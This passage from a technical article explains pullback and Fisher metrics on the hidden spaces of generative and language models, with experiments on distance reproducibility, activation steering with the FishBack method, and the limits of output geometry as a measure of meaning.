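Syrota and colleagues take a more general approach, studying models that generate data by drawing a hidden vector z and passing it through a network called a decoder. Two such models can produce the same distribution of data even when a nonlinear map relates their hidden vectors, which is more freedom than the matrix A allows. They therefore ask which distances between hidden vectors are the same in all equivalent models, rather than trying to identify the vectors themselves.

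Their solution is to measure a path between two hidden vectors by decoding every point on it and measuring the resulting path in the data space. For a small step s from a hidden vector z, the decoded step is Js, where J is the matrix of the decoder's slopes at z. The inner product of two such steps s and t is then (Js)·(Jt). Geometers call this the pullback metric, because it brings the metric of the data space back to the hidden space. Two equivalent decoders trace out the same surface, so they give the same lengths and angles along it, just as a road has the same length whichever projection is used to map it.

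The proof assumes that the hidden space is closed and bounded, that different hidden vectors give different outputs, that J has full rank, and that all the decoders considered trace out the same surface. Syrota and colleagues also prove that straight-line distances between hidden vectors are identifiable only if that surface has no curvature.

They tested this by training 30 models from different random starts and measuring distances between the same 100 pairs of test images in each. On both handwritten digits and photographs of faces, shortest-path distances varied less between runs, relative to their average, than straight-line distances did. The model for faces didn't guarantee the second assumption. The results are good evidence that shortest-path distances are reproducible, but the experiment didn't test whether they match how similar the images are.

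The construction also works for a language model's last layer, with distributions over tokens in place of the data space. The softmax maps each context vector to a distribution, and if the differences between token vectors span the space, different context vectors give different distributions and the map's Jacobian has full rank. Syrota and colleagues concede that the metric on the data space remains a choice and affects every distance, but argue that units of measurement usually guide it. Probabilities have no such units, but Chentsov's theorem singles out the Fisher metric on distributions, up to scale. Pulling that metric back through the softmax gives H(x).

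Cov(g) also follows from another distance between outputs, without assuming uniform predictions. This argument does not appear in the works cited here. Adding δ changes the score of token y by δ·g(y). If we subtract the average change over the vocabulary, the mean square of what remains is δ·(Cov(g)δ) in every context. Cov(g) is therefore the metric for the logit distance, which Nielsen and colleagues used to compare models. Its advantage is that it is the same everywhere, but it weights score changes equally for likely and almost impossible tokens. It also violates Chentsov's axiom, because splitting a token in two doubles its weight.

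### Inner layers

*FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) pulls the Fisher metric back to inner vectors, using the Jacobian J of the layers between an inner vector and the context vector. A displacement δ of the inner vector then has squared length δ·(JᵀHJδ). This length is unchanged by any change of coordinates that the later layers undo, even for queries and keys. Yao and colleagues prove that, without rotary encoding, no fixed inner product is invariant for queries and keys, since doubling every key would multiply the inner product of two keys by four.

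Wang and colleagues steered towards three verb forms and compared their method with the same method using the identity in place of the Fisher metric. Both had to reach the same probability for the target form. The table gives the median ratio of the two methods' divergence in unrelated outputs, where values above 1 favour the Fisher metric.

| Model and layers | Ratio with the metric removed | Ratio with an added difference of averages |
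|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, layers 3 to 11 | 1.30 | 1.42 |
| Llama-3-8B, layers 8 and 16 | 1.79 | 2.22 |
| Qwen3-8B, layers 6 and 18 | 2.45 | 1.77 |

At the deepest layers tested in the two larger models, removing the metric no longer had a significant effect. A difference of averages is already a displacement, so correcting its type can't explain the gain in the last column.

Some of the gain is guaranteed, however, because the metric measures change in the output and the method minimises that change by design for small steps. The experiment therefore mainly tests whether the approximation still holds for steps of practical size. Picozzi tested the approximation for small steps in 11 models, and the ratio of actual to predicted divergence had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224. The approximation predicted changes in output accurately, but the test did not measure changes in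 meaning.

The full-rank assumption is also doubtful at inner layers. In the early and middle layers of the two larger models, Wang and colleagues found an effective rank below 0.2 percent of the 4,096 dimensions, or about eight directions, so most displacements there have almost no length under their metric. But the metric is based only on the next-token prediction. An inner vector can also affect later positions through attention, so a displacement with almost no length may still change predictions later in the text.

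### Same next token, different meaning

A model could predict "cold" with high probability after both "The opposite of hot is" and "In January, Siberia is extremely". The two predictions would then be close under the Fisher metric, although the texts have little in common. Two concept directions can be close for the same reason. A sincere and a sarcastic reply may both begin "What a wonderful idea", so a displacement from sincerity to sarcasm may barely change the next-token prediction.

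Picozzi's results suggest that the output geometry captures only some of the meaning of texts. For each of ten models, Picozzi computed the distances between its predicted distributions for the same set of texts, without using internal vectors. These distances ranked pairs of texts similarly across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.88, compared with 0.62 for distances between middle-layer vectors. Models trained to predict similar text should make similar predictions, so this result alone is weak evidence about meaning. Picozzi then compared the distances shared by the models with those from a separate model that encodes the meaning of sentences. The correlation was highest, at 0.44, for prompts whose next word answers a factual question, and fell to 0.23 after controlling for surface similarity between the texts.

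An output metric can also place related inputs far apart. Modell and colleagues found that distances along the curve of date vectors closely match distances in the calendar. Suppose we ask a model which day of the month follows 3 March and which follows 4 March. If it confidently answers "4" and "5", the two predictions have almost no tokens in common, so the Fisher distance between them is close to its maximum, as it would be for any two days with different answers.
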